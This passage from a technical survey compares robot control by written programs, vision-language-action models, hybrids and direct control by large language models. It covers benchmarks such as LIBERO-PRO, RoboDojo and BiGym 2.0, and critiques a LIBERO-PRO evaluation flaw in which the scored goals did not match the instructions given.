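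Here, a program for a version of the mug task reached 57% on the layouts used for development, which suggests that RAX's plateau is not a limit on programs in general. The scenes and scoring differed, so this figure is not directly comparable with RAX's.

*PyRUA-REAL* reports a higher average on the same 42 tasks, 84.4%, but its figures are inconsistent. The category scores in its main table average 85.5%, and it gives success on the generalisation tasks as 72.3% in one place and 41.2% in another.

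For new tasks, 83% of the code that runs comes from the shared library. But only 14,000 of the library's about 66,000 lines handle the perception, motion and manipulation that all tasks share. The rest are programs for individual tasks and code for particular kinds of object.

### What transfers from simulation

Li and colleagues point out that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot. RAX's agents developed their real-robot programs on the robots themselves, so its results don't show whether programs transfer from simulation. The charger program in *ACE-CaP-0* is a direct test, and it failed before reaching the socket because it could not grasp the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than the real ones, and the simulated depth camera did not have the real camera's blind spots at close range. The team thinks the program relied on information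 that the real sensors did not provide.

Programs transferred much better in CaP-X, where they relied on high-level functions to interpret images and depth. The two cases suggest that the order of steps transfers more easily than code that interprets raw images and depth. Adding realistic sensor errors to the simulation might help such code transfer, much as DrEureka varies friction and mass when it trains a policy.

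In *ACE-CaP-0*, simulation was more useful when the agent used it to answer a specific question, such as whether an approach path would avoid an obstacle. A trial on the robot could then show whether the grasp at the end of that path worked.

### What has to be measured on the robot

Small errors in measuring the robot's surroundings can make a program fail. In PyRUA-REAL, a gripper kept closing on air above a towel because the stored table height was 25 to 35 mm too high. The agent changed the program to measure the table near the gripper, and in the next recorded attempt the gripper picked up the towel on its first descent.

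The same kind of error would affect the library in *Embodied Turing Machines*, which uses the table height to locate objects. If the camera's line of sight moves 3 cm sideways for every 10 cm it descends, a table 3 cm lower than expected shifts the estimated position by 9 mm. Hu and colleagues tested the library only in simulation, where the benchmark supplies the table height, camera details and object shapes. On a real robot, someone would have to measure these and readjust the grip widths and carrying speeds.

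Position estimates from cameras also need checking. RAX's agent used touch to locate a hole in the peg board and found that the wrist camera's estimates were off by 6.4 mm in one direction. After the agent corrected for this error, the next peg went in on the first try.

Sometimes a check reports a failure even though the robot has done the task correctly. During a game of tic-tac-toe in PyRUA-REAL, the program reported that a ring had landed 80.6 mm from its target because it had detected two touching rings as one. With the detector fixed, the same image showed an error of 5.7 mm, well within the limit.

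### How narrow the finished programs are

The programs usually work when objects are in new positions, but they depend on many other details. The air fryer program locates the fryer and its handle in every run, and it worked after people moved and turned the fryer. But it uses fixed sizes for the fryer and its handle, which the agent measured during its first attempt. A different model of fryer would need new measurements and perhaps a different grasp.

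A change in the task can have the same effect. In another RAX experiment, a person hid a cube under one of four cups and shuffled the cups, and the robot had to find the cube. When the person dropped the cube into an upright cup and turned the cup over, the program did not recognise what had happened, and it stopped. The agent added a detector for this case and finished the task. When a red wedge replaced the cube, the agent kept 20 of the program's 41 functions unchanged. On LIBERO-PRO, a program that had solved every ordinary layout failed every time a cabinet stood on the other side of the table, until the agent revised the program.

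The library in *Embodied Turing Machines* also did worse when scenes looked different. On RoboDojo's generalisation tasks, it succeeded in 77.3% of attempts in standard scenes but only 54.1% in scenes with new objects, rooms and distractors.

An agent may write a more general program if it is told what conditions the program must handle. Wang and colleagues first asked agents to write programs for 32 RoboDojo tasks that would work in hidden test scenes. They then gave the agents the exact range of positions and angles to expect and let them continue. Success at stacking bowls rose from 0% to 86.4%, and average success rose in all five task categories, though success at swapping blocks fell from 68.2% to 59.1%. The agents also had more time to explore, so the extra information may not account for all of the improvement.

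## Programs against vision-language-action models on LIBERO-PRO

Neural networks also fail when a scene changes, and most comparisons of how they and programs handle such changes use the benchmark LIBERO-PRO. It modifies LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a single robot arm that had become the standard test for VLAs. The comparisons use four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the instruction identifies a bowl by its location, such as between the plate and the ramekin. In Object, the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket. Goal has ten different goals in one scene, and Long has tasks with several steps. Developers usually train a VLA on about 50 human demonstrations of each task.

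### Why high LIBERO scores can mislead

By 2025, many VLAs succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that much of this was memorisation. They describe a task as

T = (l, e, G),

where l is the instruction, e the scene and G the test for success. LIBERO's tests keep the instruction, objects, surroundings and goal from training. Only the starting positions change, by amounts too small to notice, so a network that replays a memorised movement can score well.

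In one task, the robot had to put salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. The robot made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".

LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Of these, later comparisons mostly use position changes, which swap objects around, and goal changes, which require a different object or action. Each suite has ten tasks with 50 attempts each, so one suite under one perturbation, called a cell below, has 500 attempts.

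Two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, scored 0% in all of these cells. A newer VLA, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 8% to 38% of attempts after position changes but in at most 1% after goal changes. These scores became the main evidence for programs over VLAs because *CaP-X*, *RHO* and *ASPIRE* all compared their results with them. *RHO*, for example, reports a success rate 3.5 times that of π0.5.

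### What the programs scored

The table gives published success rates in percent, averaged over Spatial, Object and Goal. VPP2 is a world action model, a neural network that predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. A dash marks a missing entry.

| System | Coding model | Position changes | Goal changes | Both | Development and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, π0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Demonstrations of the original tasks |
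| π0.5 | None | 25 | 1 | 13 | Demonstrations of the original tasks |
| VPP2 | None | 50 | – | – | Demonstrations of the original tasks |
| CaP-Agent0 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 16 | 18 | New programs during each attempt |
| RHO | – | – | – | 45 | One frozen program, developed on the original tasks |
| ASPIRE | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77 | 67 | 72 | Frozen programs, each debugged on its perturbed task |
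| RAX | – | 84 | – | – | Frozen programs, developed on the original layouts |
| Encore | – | – | 96 | – | One frozen program per task |
| OpenRUA | Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 92 | New code during each attempt |

The rows differ in how much practice and time the agents had, as well as in whether a program or a neural network controls the arm. RHO and RAX are closest to the VLAs' situation because their agents never practised on a perturbed task. ASPIRE's agents practised on perturbed tasks, with up to 75 trial runs per task according to Huang and colleagues, though the final test used other layouts. OpenRUA's agent could spend hours on a single attempt.

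The Encore figure comes from Li and colleagues. Encore's programs drew on demonstrations of the original tasks, none of which showed the new goal. Without any demonstrations, Encore still reached 94%. A new run of ASPIRE with the same model reached 89%. The choice of model matters a great deal here, as on other robot tasks. Lu and colleagues report that ASPIRE with Claude Opus 5.5 averages 99% over all 80 perturbed tasks, including those in Long.

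CaP-Agent0's lead over π0.5 is much smaller, and it depends on which cells go into the average. Fu and colleagues list six cells, in the order Object, Goal, Spatial, with the position change before the goal change in each suite. The averages are

π0.5: (17 + 1 + 38 + 0 + 20 + 1) / 6 = 12.83%

CaP-Agent0: (22 + 18 + 26 + 17 + 12 + 14) / 6 = 18.17%.

π0.5 leads CaP-Agent0 25% to 20% over the three position cells, but CaP-Agent0 leads 16.3% to 0.7% over the three goal cells. CaP-Agent0's overall advantage therefore comes entirely from goal changes. Fu and colleagues attribute the VLAs' low scores on the goal cells to the different instructions in their training data.

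### The VLAs received the wrong instruction

A simpler explanation is that the official LIBERO-PRO evaluation took each instruction from the name of the task's file, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboDuo*. When the benchmark's designers changed a goal, they kept the old file name, so a VLA that followed its instruction perfectly would fail. It might, for example, be told to put the coffee pot on the stove and then be scored on whether the frying pan was there.

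Zhou and colleagues' formula for a goal change has the same mismatch. It replaces the success test G but leaves the instruction l unchanged. Fu and colleagues describe a test in which the instruction does change, and it presumably did for CaP-Agent0, but their VLA figures are identical to the official ones.

Wang and colleagues retested a π0.5 network that they had trained on the same four suites, this time with instructions that matched the scored goals. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with the published ones.

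| Suite | Position, published | Position, new test | Goal, published | Goal, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 20.0 | 63.6 | 1.0 | 60.6 |
| Object | 17.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 25.2 |
| Goal | 38.0 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 24.2 |
| Long | 8.0 | 12.6 | 1.0 | 11.2 |

The position scores help separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of using a different trained network. In Object, Goal and Long, they rose by only 1 to 5 points, so the two networks seem about equally capable there. The goal scores in the same suites rose by 10 to 24 points, probably mostly because of the correct instruction. Spatial is harder to interpret because its position score also tripled, which suggests that something else differed between the tests.

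*HarnessPAI* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) got a similar result with the official π0.5 network for LIBERO, which succeeded in 30.1% of attempts after goal changes and 39.7% after position changes.

The correct instruction does not help every VLA. X-VLA scored 0% to 18% on the four goal cells in the new test, compared with 0% to 10% in the published one, so its failures probably do reflect a poor grasp of instructions.

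### Which claims survive

CaP-Agent0 lost its lead over π0.5 in the new test. Over the same six cells, π0.5 averaged 38.8%, about twice CaP-Agent0's 18.2%, and it scored higher on both kinds of change.

RHO's large lead disappears too. Its 45.0% is somewhat above the 38.8%, but a second π0.5 network, which Wang and colleagues also trained on the 90 tasks of another LIBERO suite, reached 47.5%. RHO and π0.5 are therefore roughly level, although RHO needed no human demonstrations.

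Among the more recent programs, ASPIRE's 72%, OpenRUA's 92% and Encore's 96% on goal changes are still well above the corresponding scores of both retested π0.5 networks. The flaw does not affect RAX's result on position changes, because these leave the original instruction correct. RAX's programs succeeded in 76.0% of such attempts over all four suites, without practising on any perturbed layout. VPP2 reached 42.3%, and the better of the retested π0.5 networks averaged 44.3%.

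RAX's programs have this advantage because they measure where every object is at the start of each attempt, so a swap changes the measured positions but not the procedure. On Long, they still succeeded in only 51.2% of attempts. Up to five more practice episodes on perturbed layouts raised that rate to 71.4% and the average over all suites to 84.4%.

A VLA can also improve if it is trained on data from the perturbed tasks. *HarnessPAI* reports that fine-tuning π0.5 on successful attempts recorded from programs raised its success rate from 34.9% to 73.7%, about the same as ASPIRE's with Opus 4.6. This is a fairer comparison with ASPIRE than the original π0.5 scores, since both methods had practice data from the perturbed tasks. But programs had to solve those tasks first to produce the VLA's training data.

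The evidence still supports a weaker claim of memorisation. The flaw does not affect the tests with missing objects and nonsense instructions, and moving objects still causes many failures. But a network that ignored its instructions could hardly have completed 60.6% of the changed goals in Spatial.

### Results on the original tasks

On the original LIBERO tasks, the best programs and the best neural networks are about equal. RAX's programs succeeded in 98.5% of attempts, compared with 98.8% for VPP2, the best of nine networks that learned from 50 demonstrations per task. VPP2's figure rests on ten starting layouts per task and RAX's on 50, which makes 400 and 2,000 attempts. The standard error of the difference is about

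√(0.985 × 0.015/2000 + 0.988 × 0.012/400) ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points, twice the gap itself. RAX's agents had up to 20 practice episodes per task instead of demonstrations.

Earlier programs did much worse. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 test on eight LIBERO tasks in which a fine-tuned OpenVLA averaged 65.0%. RoboPro, a model trained to write robot programs, reached 52.4%, and Code as Policies reached 14.8%. RoboPro wrote its programs without demonstrations of these tasks or practice on them.

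Newer systems do not always do better. *HarnessPAI* cites a score of 18.3% on the original Spatial, Object and Goal tasks for OpenETA, a 2026 system that uses code without a learned action model. The large gap between OpenETA and RAX suggests that the model, the available functions and the amount of practice matter more than whether a system uses code.

### Programs trail a fine-tuned VLA in BiGym 2.0

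LIBERO-PRO comparisons rarely give programs and VLAs the same inputs. CaP-Agent0, for instance, can call separate perception and grasping networks. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods under more similar conditions on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that has to keep its balance while its arms work. Every method received three small camera images (84 by 84 pixels) and the robot's joint measurements, and used the same controller for walking and balance.

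π0.5 learned each task from 60 human demonstrations. A coding agent saw a video of one, from three cameras, and could use 101,000 control steps for practice, or about 34 minutes of robot time. It had no camera calibration and no function for calculating joint angles. The frozen program then ran in 100 new attempts. The next table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three development sessions for each coding model. ACT is a smaller network that also learned from the 60 demonstrations.

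| Task | π0.5 | ACT | Claude Opus 5.5 program | GPT-6 Astra program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a box | 19 | 61 | 71 | 54 |
| Reach with either hand | 90 | 81 | 100 | 89 |
| Reach with both hands | 58 | 30 | 78 | 89 |
| Close a drawer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Open a drawer | 99 | 92 | 99 | 99 |
| Close a dishwasher | 79 | 93 | 33 | 100 |
| Move a plate | 65 | 60 | 20 | 14 |
| Move two plates | 68 | 39 | 15 | 16 |
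| Load cups | 92 | 56 | 28 | 21 |
| Average | 75 | 68 | 61 | 65 |

The last three tasks account for the VLA's entire lead. Over the other six, π0.5 averages about 74%, while Opus's programs average 80% and Astra's 88%. The programs did well at reaching with both hands because they could give each arm its own target and correct its position separately. When carrying plates and cups, they rarely kept a secure grip as the robot's steps shook its body.

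Some low scores come from sessions that never produced a working program, rather than from programs that work only some of the time. Opus scored 33% on the dishwasher task, with a standard error of 33 points, because one session produced a program that always worked and two produced programs that never did. Someone who ran three sessions and tested each program a few times could keep the one that worked.

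The restricted inputs also limited the programs' success. In separate sessions with an earlier version of the simulator, Zhang and colleagues gave Astra larger images, camera calibration and a function for calculating joint movements. Average success rose from 53% to 76%, and success at loading cups rose from 32% to 85%. The average cost of a session fell from $12.10 to $8.70. The 76% is close to π0.5's 75%, but π0.5 did not get the larger images, and the simulator versions differed.

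BiGym 2.0 is good evidence that a fine-tuned VLA can beat programs when both have only small images and direct joint commands. But robots usually come with calibrated cameras and software for calculating joint angles, and engineers would have little reason to withhold them from a coding agent.

### Programs and agents that call a VLA

A program can also use a VLA as one of its primitives. The program or agent chooses the next step and checks the result, while the VLA makes the movements that are hard to describe in code. Such hybrids can use an existing VLA without changing it.

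In Harness VLA, a language model chooses between ordinary motion functions and a VLA, which it can call again if a step fails. Pigey works similarly, with one choice per step. Zetta keeps its VLA fixed and uses code to detect errors and recover from them, improving this code with experience.

Wang and colleagues' system, RoboDuo, gives the VLA one try at the whole task. If a check finds the task incomplete, the program hands the remaining steps to a second VLA, trained on short movements such as grasping one object. Each step gets up to three tries. HarnessPAI's frozen programs locate the objects, call π0.5 for the movements it does well, and check the outcome.

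The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO-PRO. Eight cells cover all four suites, and six leave out Long.

| Hybrid | Cells | VLA alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDuo | 8 | 32.1 | 39.3 |
| Pigey | 6 | 12.8 | 53.3 |
| Zetta | 4 | 32.0 | 71.1 |
| Harness VLA with Claude Code | 8 | 50.0 | 82.4 |
| Harness VLA with GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 50.0 | 92.6 |
| HarnessPAI | 6 | 34.9 | 96.5 |

Pigey's improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Its 12.8% baseline equals the published π0.5 average, which includes the goal cells with the wrong instruction. Compared with the 38.8% from the new test, the gain would be about 15 points instead of 40. Pigey also received a signal from the simulator when the task was done, which a real robot would not have.

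RoboDuo shows that checking and retrying alone is not enough. With X-VLA in place of π0.5, average success rose only from 4.95% to 5.70%, because neither VLA could make the required movements in most cells. A better coding model helped somewhat. When GPT-6 Astra wrote RoboDuo's programs and could add ordinary motion commands after a failure, the average with π0.5 reached 43.0%.

HarnessPAI's score includes layouts its agent had already practised on, 15 of the 50 for each task. This cannot have raised the result much. Even if every attempt on those 15 layouts succeeded, the success rate on the other 35 would be

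(0.965 × 50 − 15) / 35 = 95.0%.

The VLA already works well on the original tasks, so there is little left to gain. Harness VLA scored 96.0%, compared with 97.0% for its VLA alone. HarnessPAI rose from 96.9% to 98.1% on three suites.

### Do hybrids still beat pure coding agents?

On LIBERO-PRO, agents that use a vision-language-action model (VLA) once outperformed agents without one. Harness VLA with Claude Code averaged 87.7% over six of the eight cells, twice the 43.8% of RATs, an agent that writes code without a VLA. It also beat ASPIRE with Opus 4.6. OpenRUA, which has no VLA either, later reached 91.8% on the same six cells and 87.0% on all eight. Harness VLA retook the lead on the eight cells when GPT-6 Astra replaced Claude Code, and ASPIRE with Opus 5.5 then reached 99%.

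The leading approach has changed with the underlying language model, and a coding agent without a VLA now has the highest score on this benchmark. These comparisons don't show whether adding a VLA to the strongest agent would help, because the systems also differ in their functions, practice and time per attempt.

SO-101 Bench, a test that Li and colleagues cite, comes closer to isolating the VLA's contribution. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 40 of 60 episodes with code alone and 51 of the same 60 when its code left the grasps to a VLA. The VLA alone completed 32, so the code and the VLA each made up for some of the other's failures. In Embodied Skill Bench, however, the strongest model succeeded less often when it could move the arm only through ready-made skills, many of them VLAs. A hybrid seems safest when the program can use the VLA for a difficult movement and take over if the VLA fails.

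LIBERO-PRO is also a poor test of the benefits of a VLA. When RoboDuo broke the tasks into short movements, 92% of its 21,771 calls were to grasp an object or put one down. Coding agents can handle most such movements with position estimates and motion planning. A VLA should be more useful for movements that are hard to calculate, such as folding cloth.

Longer tasks create another difficulty, because each call has to start from the scene the previous one left. Li and colleagues describe a study in which one VLA picking skill succeeded 96.5% of the time on its own, but an agent that chained such skills completed only 19.5% of the planned steps on average. BATON, another hybrid, therefore checks the view from the robot's wrist camera before each call to the VLA and restores the scene if an earlier step has disturbed it. With the same VLA, coding model and practice budget, its success rate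 across 26 long simulated tasks was 63.5%, compared with 23.1% for Harness VLA. In 40 trials across two placing tasks on a real arm, BATON succeeded 47.5% of the time, Harness VLA 27.5% and π0.5 alone 7.5%.

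## Acting directly, writing a program or training a policy

A general model can also control a robot directly, choosing each movement itself instead of writing a program or calling a VLA. This rarely worked before September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. An agent built on such a model can now act directly, write a program, or train a policy.

### How GPT-6 Astra moves a robot

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested GPT-6 Astra on all 42 RoboDojo tasks. At each turn, the model receives the instruction, images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, the position, angle and opening of each gripper, and the text of all earlier turns. It then names a target for one or both hands, in metres and degrees. A request to move the right hand and close its gripper could look like this:

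```python
move_eef({"right_x": 0.39, "right_y": -0.03, "right_z": 0.78,
          "right_gripper": 0})
```

Ordinary software rejects targets that are out of reach. For reachable targets, it calculates the joint angles, moves the arm, and returns new images and how far the hand ended up from its target. The model has no ready-made function for picking up or placing an object, and no network trained on robot data is involved. The model can make up to 100 calls per attempt.

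GPT-6 Astra can correct some of its own mistakes. In one test, the researchers reversed the sign of all coordinates without telling the model, although the permitted ranges in the tool's description gave it a hint. As the model reached for a pair of scissors, the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table, and the model wrote that it had confused forward and back. It lifted the scissors on its 19th call. It succeeded in four of eight attempts with reversed coordinates, all on layouts it had solved under normal conditions.

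### Strengths and weaknesses on RoboDojo

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts, averaged over five groups of tasks. DM0.5, the best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard on 10 September, succeeded in 19.34%. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra, direct control | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.50 | 10.95 |
| Precision | 4.00 | 16.75 |
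| Long-horizon | 8.25 | 19.50 |
| Memory | 38.67 | 47.44 |
| Open | 31.00 | 2.08 |
| Average | 22.48 | 19.34 |

The ranking depends on the Open group, which includes tasks such as solving an equation with blocks. Without it, DM0.5 would lead 23.7% to 20.4%. RoboDojo has no training demonstrations for the Open tasks, which probably explains why the trained policies did so badly on them.

Results on single tasks differ even more. GPT-6 Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, while no public policy exceeded 0.7%. It built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best policy. In a mahjong task, it could pick the right tile but never completed the task, while the best policy succeeded 90% of the time. The model's plan often seemed right, but it lifted to the wrong height, approached at the wrong angle or corrected too late.

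The comparison is not quite even, because GPT-6 Astra received a description of each task and its scoring stages, and the policies did not. Direct control also soon lost its lead. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard from 9 October on which the best policy had reached 32.26% and direct control was in tenth place.

The result is weak evidence about general models as a class. With the same interface, GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.88% of attempts and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92%. GPT-6 Astra reached 26.92% with a different interface, described by Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*. It succeeded in only 11.1% of attempts on a set of tasks the same researchers built, which require exact alignment and combined turning and shifting.

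Direct control on physical robots has been risky. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests after the model's movements damaged equipment, and only one of the 33 attempts they kept fully succeeded. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports other tests, on eight robots, in which the model picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

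### Tokens and waiting time

Direct control needs many model calls, and each call usually includes the history of the attempt so far. If every turn adds k tokens to that history, n calls process

k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2

tokens in total, so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the tokens. The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, recorded 1.132 billion tokens for 50 direct-control attempts on RoboDojo, or 22.6 million per attempt. About 98% were cheaper cached input.

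Thirteen of those 50 attempts succeeded. When GPT-6 Astra instead reviewed and corrected movements proposed by the VLA π0.5, 24 succeeded, and total token use fell to 625 million. Average token use per success fell from about 87 million to 26 million.

Waiting for the model is a bigger problem when the robot has to keep its balance. On a simulated obstacle course, GPT-6 Astra supplied body poses for a humanoid, and a trained controller followed them. Thirty seconds of motion took 250 model calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes. The simulation paused during every call, but a real robot would have fallen over. Even with the pauses, none of the five attempts reached the goal.

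Giving a model more time raises success when the simulation waits for it to act. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the model prepared notes and code from training demonstrations and was then allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. It reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, about three times its success rate at the normal limit. The average attempt took more than three hours, and the model was no longer purely acting directly, because the prepared code could suggest movements. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, simply putting one demonstration into the prompt lowered success from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and to 12.9% with text.

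Long attempts also strain real hardware. One robot hand stalled during repeated grasps and heated up to 62 °C, which interrupted the attempt.

### The Embodied First Exam

In most studies, researchers decide in advance how the agent will control the robot. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left that choice to the agent. It has 1,156 simulated tasks and 47 robots, and the main results cover 456 hard "core" tasks. The researchers chose these by removing tasks that they judged easy or that GPT-6 Luna had solved. This may have made the core set harder for GPT-6 Astra, which belongs to the same model family.

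Each task has up to three settings:

| Setting | What the agent can observe | Resets | Simulation waits for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Full simulator state | Unlimited | Yes |
| Standard | The robot's sensors | Usually none | Yes |
| Realtime | The robot's sensors | Usually none | No |

In the Privileged setting, the agent experiments in the simulator and then submits a recorded movement or, for some tasks, a controller program. A separate checker runs the submission. In the other two settings, the agent has to complete the task live.

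The next table gives the percentage of tests that each of the four leading agents solved. The other four agents solved between 2.4% and 6.4% of the Standard tests.

| Agent | Standard (456 tests) | Privileged (391 tests) | Realtime (54 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6 | 77.5 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0 | 59.3 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1 | 42.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 37.6 | 7.4 |

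The columns cover different tasks, so settings can only be compared on tasks tested in both. On the 391 tasks with both Privileged and Standard tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of the Privileged tests and 30% of the Standard ones. On the 54 tasks with both Standard and Realtime tests, it solved 23 of the Standard tests and 17 of the Realtime ones. The harness also matters, as GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the Standard tests in OpenAI's Codex but 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

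To explain the gap between the Privileged and Standard settings, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra some of the help that the Standard setting lacks, using the same 391 tasks. Its success rate rose from 28% to 45% when it could look up the exact state of every object, to 53% with unlimited resets, and to 68% with both. Resets could return to saved states, so the agent could practise a difficult step without repeating the whole task.

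Giving the agent exact state helped little with steps that required precision, such as fitting parts together. GPT-6 Astra had failed at such a step in 91 tests. A repeat run with no added help solved 19% of them, a run with exact state 21%, and a run with resets 36%. An agent that knows where a part is still has to learn how the part behaves when pushed, and resets let it do so without ruining the attempt.

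### What the agents chose

A coding agent classified 1,489 sampled attempts by control approach. In the Standard setting, agents used direct control in 61% of attempts. They wrote programs in 82% of Privileged attempts and 97% of Realtime attempts. Only six of the 1,489 attempts counted as training a policy.

These shares do not show which approach works better. The rules of each setting favour certain choices. A Privileged submission must be a recorded movement or a program, and a Realtime task continues while the model thinks. The tasks also differ, since the Realtime tests all involve changing scenes. An agent may choose an approach because it suits the task, because the instructions suggest it, or because it is easiest to start with. Measuring the effect of the approach would require assigning different approaches to the same model on the same tasks.

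A soccer task comes closer to comparing trained policies with hand-written programs. Each agent controlled two humanoid robots joint by joint, so it first needed a way to make them walk. In the version with a graphics card, agents trained a policy in 10 of 12 Standard attempts and 7 of 8 Realtime attempts. They won three Standard matches and one Realtime match, all with trained policies. In the version without a graphics card, agents wrote the walking movements by hand and won none of their 20 matches. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 in a Standard match with a trained policy and lost 3–13 with a hand-written gait.

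However, the first version also provided a reinforcement learning library, fast copies of the match for training, and a training example in the instructions. Any of these could explain the difference in results. Of the 17 attempts that used training, 13 did not win. In the Privileged setting, agents also won without a graphics card, but only by reusing the opponent's walking network.

### Deciding in advance or after each tool call

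*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) kept both the model and its tools fixed. In its system, URAI, a programming agent writes tools before the test, such as one that picks up an object, carries it and puts it down. During an attempt, a second agent looks at the scene, calls a tool, and sees the result before choosing the next. The paper compared this with direct control and with a program that called the same tools but was written before the robot moved. The table shows the results on five RoboDojo tasks, with five attempts at each.

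| Model | How it acts | Success | Minutes per attempt | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Direct control | 16% | 13.8 | 6,900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Program written in advance | 24% | 7.0 | 4,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Decision after each tool call | 52% | 9.4 | 4,700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Direct control | 32% | 17.4 | 32,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Program written in advance | 24% | 15.1 | 38,000 |
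| Claude Opus 5.5 | Decision after each tool call | 60% | 13.4 | 20,000 |

Together, the two models succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts with direct control, 12 of 50 with programs written in advance, and 28 of 50 when they chose the next step after each tool call. Good tools therefore brought no overall gain here until the models could observe the result of each call. Across all four models in the study, choosing the next step after each call succeeded in 53% of attempts and direct control in 18%.

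The program ran only once, a disadvantage that has little to do with using code. The model could inspect the scene and make dry runs beforehand, but it could not revise the program after a failure. The programs in RHO and RAX were frozen only after many practice attempts. The result is therefore good evidence against trusting an untested program, but little evidence about how well a tested one would work.

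URAI and direct control differ in more than the timing of their decisions. One tool contained a procedure made for the block-swapping task, on which URAI succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and direct control in none. Without that task, URAI's lead is smaller, with a success rate of 42.5% against 22.5% for direct control. The figures also exclude the time and tokens spent writing the tools.

### Code against single tool calls

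A program can also be a few lines long and run in the middle of an attempt. In PyRUA-Lean, the system built by Si and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra writes a short piece of Python, sees what it prints and any images it requests, and then writes the next piece. In one attempt, a single piece of code replaced four separate calls. In simplified form, with some invented names:

```python
target = plate_top() + bowl_base_offset()
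if move_to(above(target)).reached:
    move_to(target)
    release()
if not robo.done:
    robo.show("head")
```

The code calculates where to put a bowl, lowers it only if the arm reached the position above the target, and requests an image only if the task is unfinished.

The main test compared an agent that wrote code with one that called the same functions one at a time, on 700 simulated tasks. Both agents used GPT-6 Astra and could also call trained VLAs. Writing code raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.7%. On tasks that both agents solved, it also cut the average number of model calls from 17.0 to 8.7, input tokens by 65%, and the cost from $1.63 to $0.74.

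This is the cleanest of these comparisons, though the agents still differed in more than the use of code. The code agent could keep measurements in variables and choose which images to see, while the single-call agent received three images after every movement. Requesting images does not explain the code agent's gain by itself, because the single-call agent's success on LIBERO-PRO fell from 83.0% to 68.5% when it also had to request them. The limit on model calls mattered more, as the single-call agent ran out of calls on 52 of the 96 tasks that only the code agent solved. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of these, at a higher cost.

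On RoboDojo, PyRUA-Lean succeeded in 51.6% of attempts without using a VLA, compared with 22.5% for the same model under direct control. Its success rate was 37.3% on the Precision tasks, compared with 4.0% for direct control, and 48.0% on the Long-horizon tasks, compared with 8.3%. But PyRUA-Lean also had a neural network that outlines objects, a function that measures their positions from several cameras, and a higher reasoning setting, while the direct-control agent had the task descriptions from the benchmark's wiki. The 29-point gap therefore reflects all the differences between the two systems, not just the method of control.

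### Leaving some movements to a trained policy

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) used PyRUA-Lean for the test mentioned earlier, in which GPT-6.1 Sol used a simulated low-cost arm to put objects in a bin, next to each other or between two others. The model succeeded in 40 of 60 attempts by writing code, and in 51 when its code left the grasps to a VLA. With direct tool calls instead of code, it succeeded in only 21 of the same 60 attempts.

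The increase from 21 to 40 came from changing the whole harness, so it cannot be credited to code alone. The increase from 40 to 51 came after adding a policy trained on 3,629 demonstrations from the same simulator. On a physical arm, the combined system succeeded in 29 of 45 attempts and the policy alone in 24, a much smaller gain than in simulation.

*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests delegation without programs on EBench, a set of 26 tasks for a simulated mobile robot with two arms. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 46.7% when it controlled the robot directly. When it could also hand control temporarily to a trained policy, the rate rose to 53.0% with π0.5 and 56.0% with a newer policy, InternW0-Δ. In both cases, it used less than half as many tokens per success. On its own, π0.5 succeeded in 41.4% of attempts and InternW0-Δ in 49.2%.

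The gain came from policies trained on the benchmark's own demonstrations, so it shows the benefit of adding such a policy rather than of calling fewer tools. Delegation also caused new failures. The policy always followed the original instruction instead of the agent's current subgoal, and the agent often let a held object slip when it took over again. Direct control scored 73.2% on short tasks but only 11.3% on tasks that required high precision.

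### When a program pays

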